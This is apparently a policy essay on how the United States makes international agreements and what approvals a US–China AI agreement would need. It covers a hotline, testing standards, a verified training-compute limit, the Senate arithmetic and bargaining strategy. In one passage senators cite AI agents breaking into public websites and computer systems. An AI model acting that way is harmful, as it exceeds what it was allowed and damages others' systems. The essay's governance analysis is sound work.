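These arrangements can have practical effects when presidents use powers they already have. In the early 1970s foreign steel producers promised to limit their exports to the United States, on the understanding that the government would not impose mandatory limits. A federal appeals court allowed the deal in 1974 because nobody could enforce it. A dissenting judge argued that many international agreements depend on good faith and that both sides had bargained and meant to keep their promises. He thought the executive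 branch had bypassed the rules Congress had set for restricting imports.

A non-binding deal is also easy to abandon. Hollis (2026) points out in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that governments can usually end one immediately and that breaking it brings no legal sanctions.

### Are the routes interchangeable?

Hathaway, a Yale law professor, wants Congress to approve nearly all agreements that now go to the Senate as treaties. Including the House would make them more democratic, and a third of the Senate could no longer block them. Hathaway also argues that they would be more reliable, because courts could often enforce them more easily and Congress could restrict the president's power to withdraw. Congress would have to approve each agreement after it was negotiated. Hathaway does not consider general advance authorisation an adequate substitute for a treaty.

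In Hathaway's account, the present division between treaties and other agreements is largely a historical accident. In the 1950s some senators feared that human rights agreements would help opponents of racial segregation, and they tried to amend the Constitution to prevent this. The amendment failed, but afterwards the government made human rights agreements only as treaties and attached reservations that made them almost unenforceable. Trade agreements developed separately, as the United States moved from protectionism towards trade deals.

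Michael Ramsey argues in the Heritage Foundation's *Treaty Clause* that the Constitution does not permit a complete substitute for the two-thirds vote, because approval by simple majorities would defeat the rule's purpose of protecting regional minorities. The framers' debates also show broad agreement that the Treaty Clause was the only way to make treaties.

The strongest textual objection to this argument comes from Article I, which forbids states to make any "treaty" but lets them make an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents. The framers therefore seem to have recognised international agreements that were not treaties. Ramsey accepts this but thinks such agreements have to be limited to minor matters, since otherwise a president could avoid the Senate by calling a treaty something else.

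Both sides claim support from what presidents do. Hathaway examined agreements from the 1980s and 1990s and found that neither side was right. Some subjects went almost entirely through one route, while others, such as investment, went through both. The large number of executive agreements does not settle the question either because, as Ramsey notes, most deal with less important matters, and presidents have continued to send the Senate the main agreements on arms control and human rights. When senators rejected the test ban in 1999, nobody thought Bill Clinton could save it by asking both houses to pass a bill.

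Judges have mostly stayed out of the dispute. In 2001 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim that the North American Free Trade Agreement was invalid without a two-thirds vote, because it held that this was a political question. A president who took an arms control agreement to both houses might therefore face little risk in court. Congress would be the greater obstacle, since senators would have to help pass a bill that reduced the Senate's power. Galbraith (2020), in *Rejoining Treaties*, expects that the Foreign Relations Committee might resist if a president tried to move a former treaty to this route.

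### In and out of Paris

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, and Barack Obama brought the United States into it the next year without asking either house of Congress to approve it. The agreement is binding as a whole, but each country sets its own emissions target and has no legal duty to meet it. Obama held that an agreement without binding targets did not need the Senate's consent, as Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School explains in Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. Another justification was that the agreement filled in details of the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

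Lawyers still disagree about how to classify the Paris Agreement. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, call it a sole executive agreement, but that label leaves out the legal support it had from the UN climate convention and existing environmental law.

Avoiding the Senate limited what American negotiators could accept. They needed a text that had no binding targets and that agencies could carry out under the Clean Air Act. The talks nearly broke down at the last moment because the draft said that developed countries "shall" take the lead in cutting emissions, and the Americans insisted on "should".

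Donald Trump announced in 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement. The agreement did not allow members to give notice in the first three years and then required them to wait another year, so the United States remained a member until November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office in January 2021, and membership resumed 30 days later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in January 2025. By then only the one-year wait applied, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The exit clause delayed the first departure by more than three years and the second by about one year, but no American law delayed either.

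### Leaving the 1992 convention

In January 2026 Trump also ordered the government to leave the climate convention itself, which no country had ever done. The United States gave formal notice on 27 February, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). The country was therefore still a member in November 2026, when it sent no official delegation to the annual climate talks in Turkey. Democratic politicians did attend and, encouraged by their party's victories in that month's congressional elections, promised that the United States would return to the Paris Agreement (Volcovici, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, 2026).

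The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. In 1798 Congress ended the country's treaties with France by statute, but modern presidents have usually acted alone. Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, and George W. Bush withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defences. When Senator Barry Goldwater challenged Carter's decision, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who had the power to end a treaty.

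Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, thinks presidents should need the same kind of approval to leave an agreement as to join it. Under this "mirror image" rule, Trump would have needed the consent of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate to leave the climate convention. Nevitt and Patel find the idea compelling but note that courts have not adopted it. They expect the withdrawal to stand, because past presidents have done the same and Congress has not passed a law to prevent it.

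### Could a later president rejoin on the 1992 vote?

Galbraith argues that the Senate's consent survives a withdrawal from the treaty. The Senate's resolutions usually do not limit the country to a single period of membership. Presidents already rely on old resolutions, sometimes ratifying a treaty years after the Senate approved it. If a withdrawal cancelled the consent, one president could erase a decision made by two-thirds of the Senate.

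Presidents have also rejoined organisations without asking Congress again. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and returned in 1980. It has left and rejoined UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, twice, and in 2025 Trump announced that it would leave again. Hathaway cites both as precedents, which are helpful but not exact because both houses of Congress approved joining UNESCO, at least, by statute and not by a treaty vote.

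Galbraith allows for exceptions. The original resolution could rule out rejoining, two-thirds of the Senate could change that resolution, or Congress could pass a law against rejoining. The treaty must also still be open to the United States. The climate convention is open to any country, but a treaty with one other government could resume only if that government agreed.

Other experts are less certain. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that the need for a new Senate vote leaves "no way back now" into the climate treaties. Gerrard takes no side in E&E News' *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*. He said nobody has ever decided whether withdrawal cancels the Senate's consent, and he thought courts might refuse to hear a challenge.

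Galbraith's argument looks stronger, at least as long as presidents can withdraw from treaties on their own. If one president could leave without a vote but the next needed 67 senators to rejoin, a temporary policy would become nearly permanent. The argument's weakness is that the Senate consented in 1992, to a treaty without binding targets and at a time when climate policy divided the parties much less. Opponents could say that a vote more than 30 years old no longer reflects the Senate's views.

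If the argument holds, a president who took office in January 2029 could return the United States to both the convention and the Paris Agreement by late May. The convention would take effect again for the United States 90 days after the president filed the papers, and the Paris Agreement 30 days after that.

Republicans are trying to prevent this. In January 2026 John Barrasso, the Wyoming senator who had opposed the Kigali Amendment, introduced the No Climate Treaties Act, which would require a two-thirds vote to join or rejoin any climate agreement. It would also restrict federal spending on agreements that had not received such a vote (The Washington Times, 2026). The bill would create the kind of statutory exception Galbraith describes. But it would normally need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Democrats gained seats in Congress in November.

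### Does Senate approval make a commitment last?

The climate record seems to suggest that Senate approval helps keep the country in an agreement. The United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement twice in a decade without a Senate vote, but it has belonged to the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved, since the 1990s. In his first term, Trump left Paris but stayed in the convention. However, the convention demanded much less, so presidents had less reason to leave it. A treaty that can win two-thirds of the Senate probably starts with broad support, which may keep the country in it whether or not senators vote.

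Senate approval gives a treaty little legal protection against a president who wants to leave it. Trump has withdrawn from the climate convention, a treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles and a treaty of friendship with Iran, all of which the Senate had approved. A 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO, the Western military alliance, without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. But the Justice Department had concluded in 2020 that the president alone has power over treaty withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026).

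Law professor Curtis Bradley, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, disagrees with the Justice Department. He thinks presidents can end treaties alone unless Congress or the Senate has said otherwise. On that view, the Senate could limit withdrawal in its resolution of ratification, and Congress could do so in a statute approving an agreement. No court has ruled on such a limit.

A domestic law can stay in force after the United States leaves an international agreement. Congress ordered the cuts in hydrofluorocarbons by statute, so companies would still have to make them if the United States left the Kigali Amendment. Obama had no such statute for Paris and planned to rely on regulations under the Clean Air Act. In 2026 Trump's administration repealed the official finding those regulations depended on, that greenhouse gases endanger the public. A president can therefore make a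 commitment more secure with a law passed by both houses than with a two-thirds vote, although the law covers only what the United States does at home.

### What presidents have to tell Congress

In 1969 a congressional subcommittee began finding agreements on military bases and aid that the executive branch had made without telling Congress. Congress responded in 1972 with the Case-Zablocki Act, which required the State Department to send Congress every binding agreement that had not gone to the Senate, within 60 days after it took effect. Presidents could still avoid reporting an agreement by making it non-binding, as Obama did with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

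Congress closed part of this gap with amendments that took effect in September 2023. The department must now report every month on binding agreements and on non-binding ones that could significantly affect foreign policy. It must report each agreement when officials conclude it and again when the agreement takes effect, explain the legal authority for it, and publish most texts within 120 days. The chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can also demand the text of a non-binding agreement. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to obtain the arrangement under which El Salvador detained people removed from the United States.

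The amendments exempt non-binding arrangements that the armed forces or intelligence agencies make under their own authority. This exception is large, since the Pentagon identified more than 6,000 such arrangements in response to a lawsuit by three law professors, according to Nixon (2026), *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked how well the State Department had complied. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) covers 311 agreements and arrangements that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Hollis counts 88 of them as non-binding.

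| Requirement | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| Report to Congress by the end of the following month | 90 of the 311 were late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports |
| Publish within 120 days | The department met the deadline about 53% of the time: 38% for binding agreements and 78% for non-binding ones |
| Explain the legal authority for each non-binding arrangement | The department used one general statement about the president's powers |

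In one case, officials concluded an agreement on 4 November 2024 and Congress did not hear of it until the end of March. Most of the causes of delay were mundane, such as slow post, translation and staff turnover. The State Department did not track which offices submitted their agreements late or ask them to confirm that they had submitted everything. GAO therefore could not be sure that the list of 311 was complete. The department accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations but refused to ask agencies to confirm that their submissions were complete.

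Even prompt reports would not give Congress a vote. Nixon, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, proposes automatically cutting off money for any agreement the department reports late, unless Congress votes to restore it. Congress has twice withheld money over unreported agreements, but the department could end the penalty by sending in the text. Nixon also favours wider use of "report-and-wait" laws, under which an agreement cannot take effect until Congress has had a set time to consider it.

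Hollis, who once worked in the State Department's treaty office, thinks compliance has worsened since GAO's review period ended. The publisher of Lawfare, a website on law and national security, has sued the department for failing to post agreements on deportations, trade and defence. In August 2026 a federal judge allowed part of the case, *The Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State*, to proceed.

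## Which approvals would an AI agreement need, and who could withhold them?

An AI agreement that calls only for the American government to do things it can already do needs the president's approval and little else. If the agreement restricts private companies, Congress also has to pass a law, whatever legal form the president chooses for the agreement.

Three possible agreements show how the approvals add up: a hotline for AI incidents, shared standards for testing advanced models, and a verified limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text of an agreement setting such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans.

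| | Incident hotline | Shared testing standards | Verified training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely route | Non-binding arrangement or sole executive agreement | Non-binding if companies volunteer, congressional-executive agreement if tests are compulsory | Article II treaty or congressional-executive agreement |
| New statute | None | Only for compulsory tests | Yes, covering training, chips, research and inspections |
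| Money | Little | Staff and computers for a testing agency | Inspectors and chip tracking for many years |
| President | Can refuse or end it | Can refuse it or veto the statute | Can refuse it or veto the statute |
| Committee chairs | Can only hold hearings | Can hold up the statute | Can hold up the treaty and the statute |
| 34 senators | Cannot block it | Can uphold a veto | Can defeat a treaty or uphold a veto |
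| 41 senators | Cannot block it | Can block the statute | Can block the statute |
| The House | Can refuse money | Can reject the statute | Can reject the statute |
| Appropriations | A rider could forbid spending on it | A rider could stop the tests | A rider could stop the inspections |
| Courts | Unlikely to intervene | Could limit what companies must disclose | Could strike down limits on research or searches without warrants |

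### Why binding a company takes a statute

Suppose a president promised China that no American company would train a model above a certain size, and a company trained one anyway. The United States would have broken its promise, but the company would not have broken American law unless Congress had made the training illegal. A treaty alone would not solve this, because both houses of Congress must pass a law to create a crime or pay inspectors.

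A president cannot make up for missing legislation by issuing an order. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority to do it (*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*). In 2008 the court held that George W. Bush could not, on his own, make state courts carry out the country's obligations under a treaty (*Medellín v. Texas*). If a president relied only on an executive agreement to order an AI company to stop training, the company could cite both cases to challenge the order.

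The Chemical Weapons Convention shows the delay this can cause. The Senate approved it in April 1997, but Congress took until October 1998 to pass the law that made chemical companies report their activities and admit inspectors.

Existing laws could cover part of an AI agreement. Export controls already let the Commerce Department decide who abroad may buy advanced chips. In November 2026 it further restricted China's access to them, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But these controls give the department no clear power over the size of the models that American companies train at home.

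A president might also be able to demand information. In October 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025. A later president could try the same if Congress keeps the law in force, but basing a ban on that law would be much harder.

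No federal law gives an agency the kind of power over AI training that the Clean Air Act gave the Environmental Protection Agency over ozone-depleting chemicals. The Supreme Court has also become stricter about how agencies use old laws, saying in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims sweeping power over an industry.

### The hotline needed no vote

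Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up an AI incident channel when they met in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced it in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which the Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments would also hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

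The leaders announced the channel as a political commitment and did not submit a treaty to the Senate. The Moscow–Washington hotline is a close precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in June 1963, weeks before they signed the test ban, with a memorandum that took effect at once and did not go to the Senate.

Congress could still obstruct the channel by refusing to fund it. Since 2011 it has used a spending rider to keep NASA and the White House science office out of most bilateral work with China. That year, Congress's auditors found that the science office had broken the rider by hosting Chinese officials. The Justice Department maintained that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. A similar rider on AI would therefore cause a legal dispute, but it could still deter officials from using the channel.

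The channel's more immediate weakness is that the White House did not define "incident". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, at talks before the summit, American officials proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Officials also can't warn Beijing about a dangerous failure at an American company unless they hear of it, and requiring companies to report every serious incident would probably take a statute.

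Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This understanding is known mainly from Bessent's interview, so it is best treated as non-binding. As commander in chief, Trump could carry out the American side by giving orders to the armed forces, without a vote in Congress.

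Describing the understanding, Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, but the second might not. He mentioned other safeguards but did not list them in the remarks AsiaOne reported. Without a published text, members of Congress would find it hard to tell whether either country had broken the understanding.

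### Testing standards: voluntary or compulsory?

The United States can agree with other governments on how to test AI models without asking Congress, as long as companies take part voluntarily. In 2024 it joined eight other countries and the European Union in a network of government testing institutes, with no vote in either house. A similar arrangement with China would need only the president's approval, an agency with enough staff, and companies willing to take part. Congress could end it by cutting the agency's budget.

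Compulsory tests would need a statute. Seventeen Democratic senators wrote to Trump on 23 September 2026, the day before the main summit events, asking him to negotiate with Xi on AI. *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic members, describes the goal as a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced models. The senators wanted the talks to cover human control of autonomous systems and technical ways to check each country's compliance. They also asked Trump to consider a pause in development by both countries, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

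The letter has no legal force, and it is weak evidence of how the Senate would vote. A little over a third of the 47 senators who then sat with the Democrats signed it, and no Republican did. Senators who did not sign may still support an agreement. But signing a letter that urges talks, like voting for the Byrd–Hagel resolution that warned about them, carries less political risk for a senator than voting on a finished text.

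One of the signers, Maria Cantwell of Washington, is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's technology legislation. If she becomes its chair in January, as would be normal, a testing bill sent there would have a sympathetic chair.

A bill already before Congress could provide the domestic part of such an agreement. Proposed by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, it would create a programme in the Energy Department to assess and monitor advanced AI models. Companies would have to take part before releasing one. In September the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They cited recent cases in which AI agents had broken into public websites and computer systems.

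If Hawley and Blumenthal's bill became law, a president could promise other governments that American models would go through government tests, because companies would already have to submit them. The bill would not itself commit China to anything, and negotiators would still need to make the American tests match the agreed standards.

In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran want to require a "kill switch" that lets a human shut down an AI system. Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte are promoting a broader bill, the Frontier Act. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might soon introduce another bill. Support for these bills shows that some Republicans accept regulation at home, but not that they would accept an agreement with China on the same subject. The 2022 vote on the Kigali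 Amendment demonstrated this difference for refrigerants.

### A limit on training

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with approval and monitoring, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. By 2025, companies had already released models trained with more FLOP than the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. Biden's reporting requirement started at 100 times the limit.

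To check compliance, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how owners use them. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep those chips in a monitored facility. Running at about half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Because the chip limit is low, the statute would cover many universities and small companies as well as the largest developers.

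The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence without larger training runs or that could make cheating easier to hide. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They argue that the danger of human extinction justifies these losses and risks, but admit that the political will does not yet exist.

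A president who accepted the draft could submit it to the Senate as a treaty, which would need 67 votes. Congress would still have to pass a statute creating the ban, the chip register, the inspection powers and the penalties, and this would usually need 60 votes in the Senate and a majority in the House. Approving the agreement in the same statute would remove the need for the 67-vote approval, which is a strong practical reason to avoid the treaty route for any agreement that restricts companies.

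Senators might resist giving up their treaty vote. Also, under a 1961 law, the government may commit to limiting its forces or weapons in a militarily significant way only through a treaty or an act of Congress. No court has decided whether a limit on AI training would count, but the law would give opponents another argument against a sole executive agreement. It would still allow approval by both houses, which is how Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on Soviet and American missiles.

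The limits might also have to change. Algorithms improve, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in a few years will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount now. Scher and colleagues would let members adjust the thresholds, and would give control of the agreement to an executive council whose only initial members were the United States and China. They want few governments involved in changes so that the council can respond quickly.

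Congress could not easily give such a council power over American companies. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that decisions members of the Montreal Protocol had made after the United States joined were political commitments, not law that American courts could enforce. Congress could instead let an American agency adjust the thresholds within set bounds, so that a council decision would take effect only when the agency issued its own rule. Senators might still object that China had a say in when the agency acted.

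Companies and researchers would probably challenge the statute in court. A ban on certain research, or on publishing it, could violate the First Amendment, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Limits on research would be harder to defend than limits on chips. Companies could also object to inspections as searches without a warrant. The Senate dealt with this in 1997 by requiring warrants for chemical weapons inspections when a company refused consent, and an AI statute could do the same.

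In September 2026, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, proposed an even stricter domestic bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would not depend on an agreement with China, so senators could attack it for restricting only American companies, the same objection that Byrd and Hagel raised about climate targets.

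Another bill, from the Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, would require advanced chips to carry location trackers so that officials can catch smuggling to China. The trackers could also help verify a limit on AI training by making chips easier to find. A House committee approved a similar bill by 42 to 0 in March 2026, and Republicans agreed to attach Cotton's to the annual defence bill, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). But industry groups lobbied against the tracker bill, arguing that customers abroad would stop trusting American products. These groups would probably object much more strongly to monitors inside American data centres.

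### The count from January 2027

Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026. From January they will hold 56 seats, including two senators who caucus with them (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*), and Republicans will hold 44. Before the election, Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47 (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*).

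The table assumes that all 100 senators vote.

| Democrats in favour | Republicans needed for 67 votes | Republicans needed for 60 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 56 (all) | 11 | 4 |
| 50 | 17 | 10 |
| 45 | 22 | 15 |
| 23 | 44 (all) | 37 |
| 16 | Not possible | 44 (all) |

If every Democrat voted in favour, a treaty would also need the votes of a quarter of the Republicans. In the old Senate, it would have needed 20 of the 53 Republicans. Republicans can still block a treaty if 10 of them defect, and a bill if three do.

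Earlier votes give a rough idea of how hard it would be to find 11 Republicans. A third of the Republicans who voted on New START in 2010 supported it, and the same share of the 44 would be 14 or 15. The share who supported the Kigali Amendment in 2022 would give about 19. The share who supported the disability convention would give only eight, enough for a bill but not for a treaty, and the share who supported the test ban in 1999 would give three, too few for either. An AI agreement with China might be less popular among Republicans than any of these, or it might do better if a Republican president submitted it.

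Democrats might not all support an agreement that Trump negotiated, and 34 of them could defeat a treaty even if every Republican voted for it. After the midterms, their leader, Chuck Schumer, promised "legislative razor wire" against Trump (CBS News's *2026 Senate midterm election results as Democrats win control* (2026)). In September he had accused Trump of negotiating away export controls on chips, while Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts said Congress should set those controls by law. Senators were already clashing over Trump's dealings with Xi, including on AI (IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026)). If Trump gave China better access to chips in return for a limit on training, he could lose the votes of Democrats who want an AI agreement.

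*The End of an Era* (2026), an article on Electoral-vote.com, reported that Democrats also won the House. This removes one obstacle, because Republican Speaker Mike Johnson had refused to take up AI bills before the election and warned Congress not to "smother American innovation". Lieu had privately suggested that Democrats create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won.

The new committee chairs will be Democrats, so a Democrat will have the power that Jesse Helms, a Republican, used to hold a treaty in the Foreign Relations Committee. Democratic leaders will also decide which agreements and bills reach the floor.

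Sixty Senate votes are enough for a bill only if the president signs it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators if all vote. A testing law that Trump opposed would therefore need as many senators as a treaty, and two-thirds of the House as well. Democrats could use their majority to abolish the 60-vote rule for bills, but they would still need two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Congress also cannot make a president sign an agreement with another government.

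### Trump's position and the case against treaties

Trump's approval is the most important until his term ends in January 2029, and his statements in 2026 have been inconsistent about whether he would give it. In a post on 14 September, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and said Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. Ten days later he hosted Xi at the summit that produced the incident channel.

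In early November, Reuters reported that Trump had said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These remarks are compatible with a hotline and perhaps with voluntary tests. They make him unlikely to sign the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as written or negotiate a limit on training, though his position changed noticeably within two months.

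Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, set a clearer limit after the September summit. He supported dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". According to Stan, the United States has also asked the G20 group of major economies not to govern AI. The executive council proposed by Scher and colleagues closely resembles what Kratsios rejected.

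Outside government, *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) makes a fuller case against binding agreements. McBride works at the Oxford Internet Institute and Thierer at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. They write that it "would be foolish for the United States to tie its own hands" because rivals would use the time to catch up or would cheat. They doubt that countries with different values can agree on what makes a model safe. They also expect checking compliance to require deep access to companies' models, data and code, which neither companies nor governments would allow.

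Scher and colleagues have a partial answer on verification. Advanced training needs thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers, so governments could count and inspect chips before they looked at anyone's code. But they concede that new training methods could weaken this approach. They also rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the research limits, which chip inspections cannot check. The objection about verification is weaker against a limit on large training runs than against a ban on research.

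McBride and Thierer also ask what would happen if other governments pressed the United States to give up free speech protections. American courts would not enforce a treaty that gave up those protections, but opponents can still point out that the country might then have an obligation to other governments that its courts would not let it meet.

### A signed convention and no advance conditions

The United States has already signed one binding agreement on AI, a convention on AI, human rights and democracy drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. The Biden administration signed it on 5 September 2024. The R Street Institute noted that the convention would have to go to the Senate and that the administration had set no date for sending it. Nothing public suggests that Biden or Trump has submitted it. Bill Clinton's administration similarly signed the Kyoto Protocol but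 never submitted it to the Senate.

A president might be able to join the AI convention without the Senate's approval. The convention requires members to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures", which leaves each government a good deal of choice, and it exempts national defence. In 2013 Barack Obama joined a convention on mercury pollution without a vote in either house because officials judged that existing law already met its terms. That argument would be harder to make for the AI convention, which covers data privacy, because the United States has no comprehensive federal law on the subject.

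No senator appears to have proposed an equivalent of the Byrd–Hagel resolution for AI by early December 2026. The letter from the 17 Democrats encouraged talks and set no conditions for approving a result. Democrats will have the majority and control the schedule from January, so Republicans could not pass a resolution like Byrd–Hagel alone. They could still write a letter promising to oppose any treaty that limited American AI more than China's. If 34 senators signed it, a president would know without a Senate vote that such a treaty could not pass.

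## What could win consent to an AI agreement, and at what price?

A president who wants an AI agreement with China needs terms that both the Chinese government and enough members of Congress will accept. Bill Clinton's negotiators could not find such terms for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. At first they wanted an option to leave the treaty after ten years and permission for limited tests, which moderate Republicans would have welcomed. According to Terry Deibel, other governments fiercely opposed both, and the Americans gave them up.

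### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this kind of bargaining a two-level game. Leaders negotiate both with foreign governments and with the people at home who can block the result. A country's win-set is the range of deals that would win approval at home. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose American and Chinese negotiators have settled everything except how many surprise inspections of the other's data centres each country may make per year. With no inspections, 50 senators would vote for the agreement, and each annual inspection allowed would add two votes. China will accept at most seven.

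| Inspections a year | Senators in favour | Enough for a treaty? | Acceptable to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | No | Yes |
| 7 | 64 | No | Yes |
| 9 | 68 | Yes | No |

Seven inspections leave the treaty three votes short. Two more would win four senators but lose China.

The president could instead seek a bill, which needs only 60 votes in the Senate but must also pass the House. Or the president could truthfully tell China that no treaty with fewer than nine inspections can pass. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. A small win-set, the range of deals that can win approval at home, can strengthen a negotiator in this way, but if it is too small, no deal is possible.

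The president could also win votes by promising something that does not need China's signature, such as more money for military research. If that gained four senators, seven inspections would be enough to win consent. But if the extra research alarmed China so much that it would accept only four inspections, support would fall to 62 votes.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a full nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not the results of technical calculations, and the two governments never agreed on a number.

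Real senators would be harder to predict than the ones in the example. Some would turn against an agreement that let more Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Putnam also argues that people who would lose little if the talks failed will accept fewer deals. A senator who expects the United States to win the AI race has little reason to compromise, though a serious accident could change that. Foreign governments hesitate to make concessions to a president who may be unable to win the Senate's consent. Chinese officials can cite the Kyoto Protocol and the comprehensive test ban treaty, both of which the United States signed and never ratified.

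Past presidents and senators used several devices to widen the range of acceptable deals. Six of them could apply to AI.

### Leaving out what is hard to check

The 1963 test ban covered only tests that other countries could detect. An AI agreement could similarly cover only very large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Daley considers a narrower bargain, in which the United States and China would declare such runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could still train models of any size. Each country would get some warning of the other's progress.

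This approach would probably help in the Senate, because companies could carry on with everything the agreement left out. However, the size of a training run is only a rough guide to danger. Banning atmospheric tests stopped the fallout from those tests, but as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a limit on training runs would still let AI improve through better algorithms and data. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer.

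How much the agreement would lose depends on where negotiators set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals that would ban runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The highest limit would affect far fewer companies, but it would allow runs a thousand times larger than the lowest would.

### Promising safeguards

John F. Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising programmes the test ban treaty allowed. For AI, a president could promise money for military uses of existing models, for safety research and for finding secret data centres. The president could also promise to keep chips ready so that American developers could resume large training runs immediately if China cheated.

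Offering military programmes in exchange for support could win over the armed forces, because the Pentagon would have many programmes to request. The offer would be less likely to win over the companies that develop most advanced AI, because military programmes would not make up for the products they could no longer build.

Keeping chips ready also shortens the time a country would need to catch up secretly during a pause, as a model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows. Gan, an economist, assumes that the following country starts six months behind the leader. It gets 81% of its early progress from the leader's ideas, and this help shrinks as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries double their computing power every six months during the pause, so after two years the follower could secretly catch up in 5.74 months.

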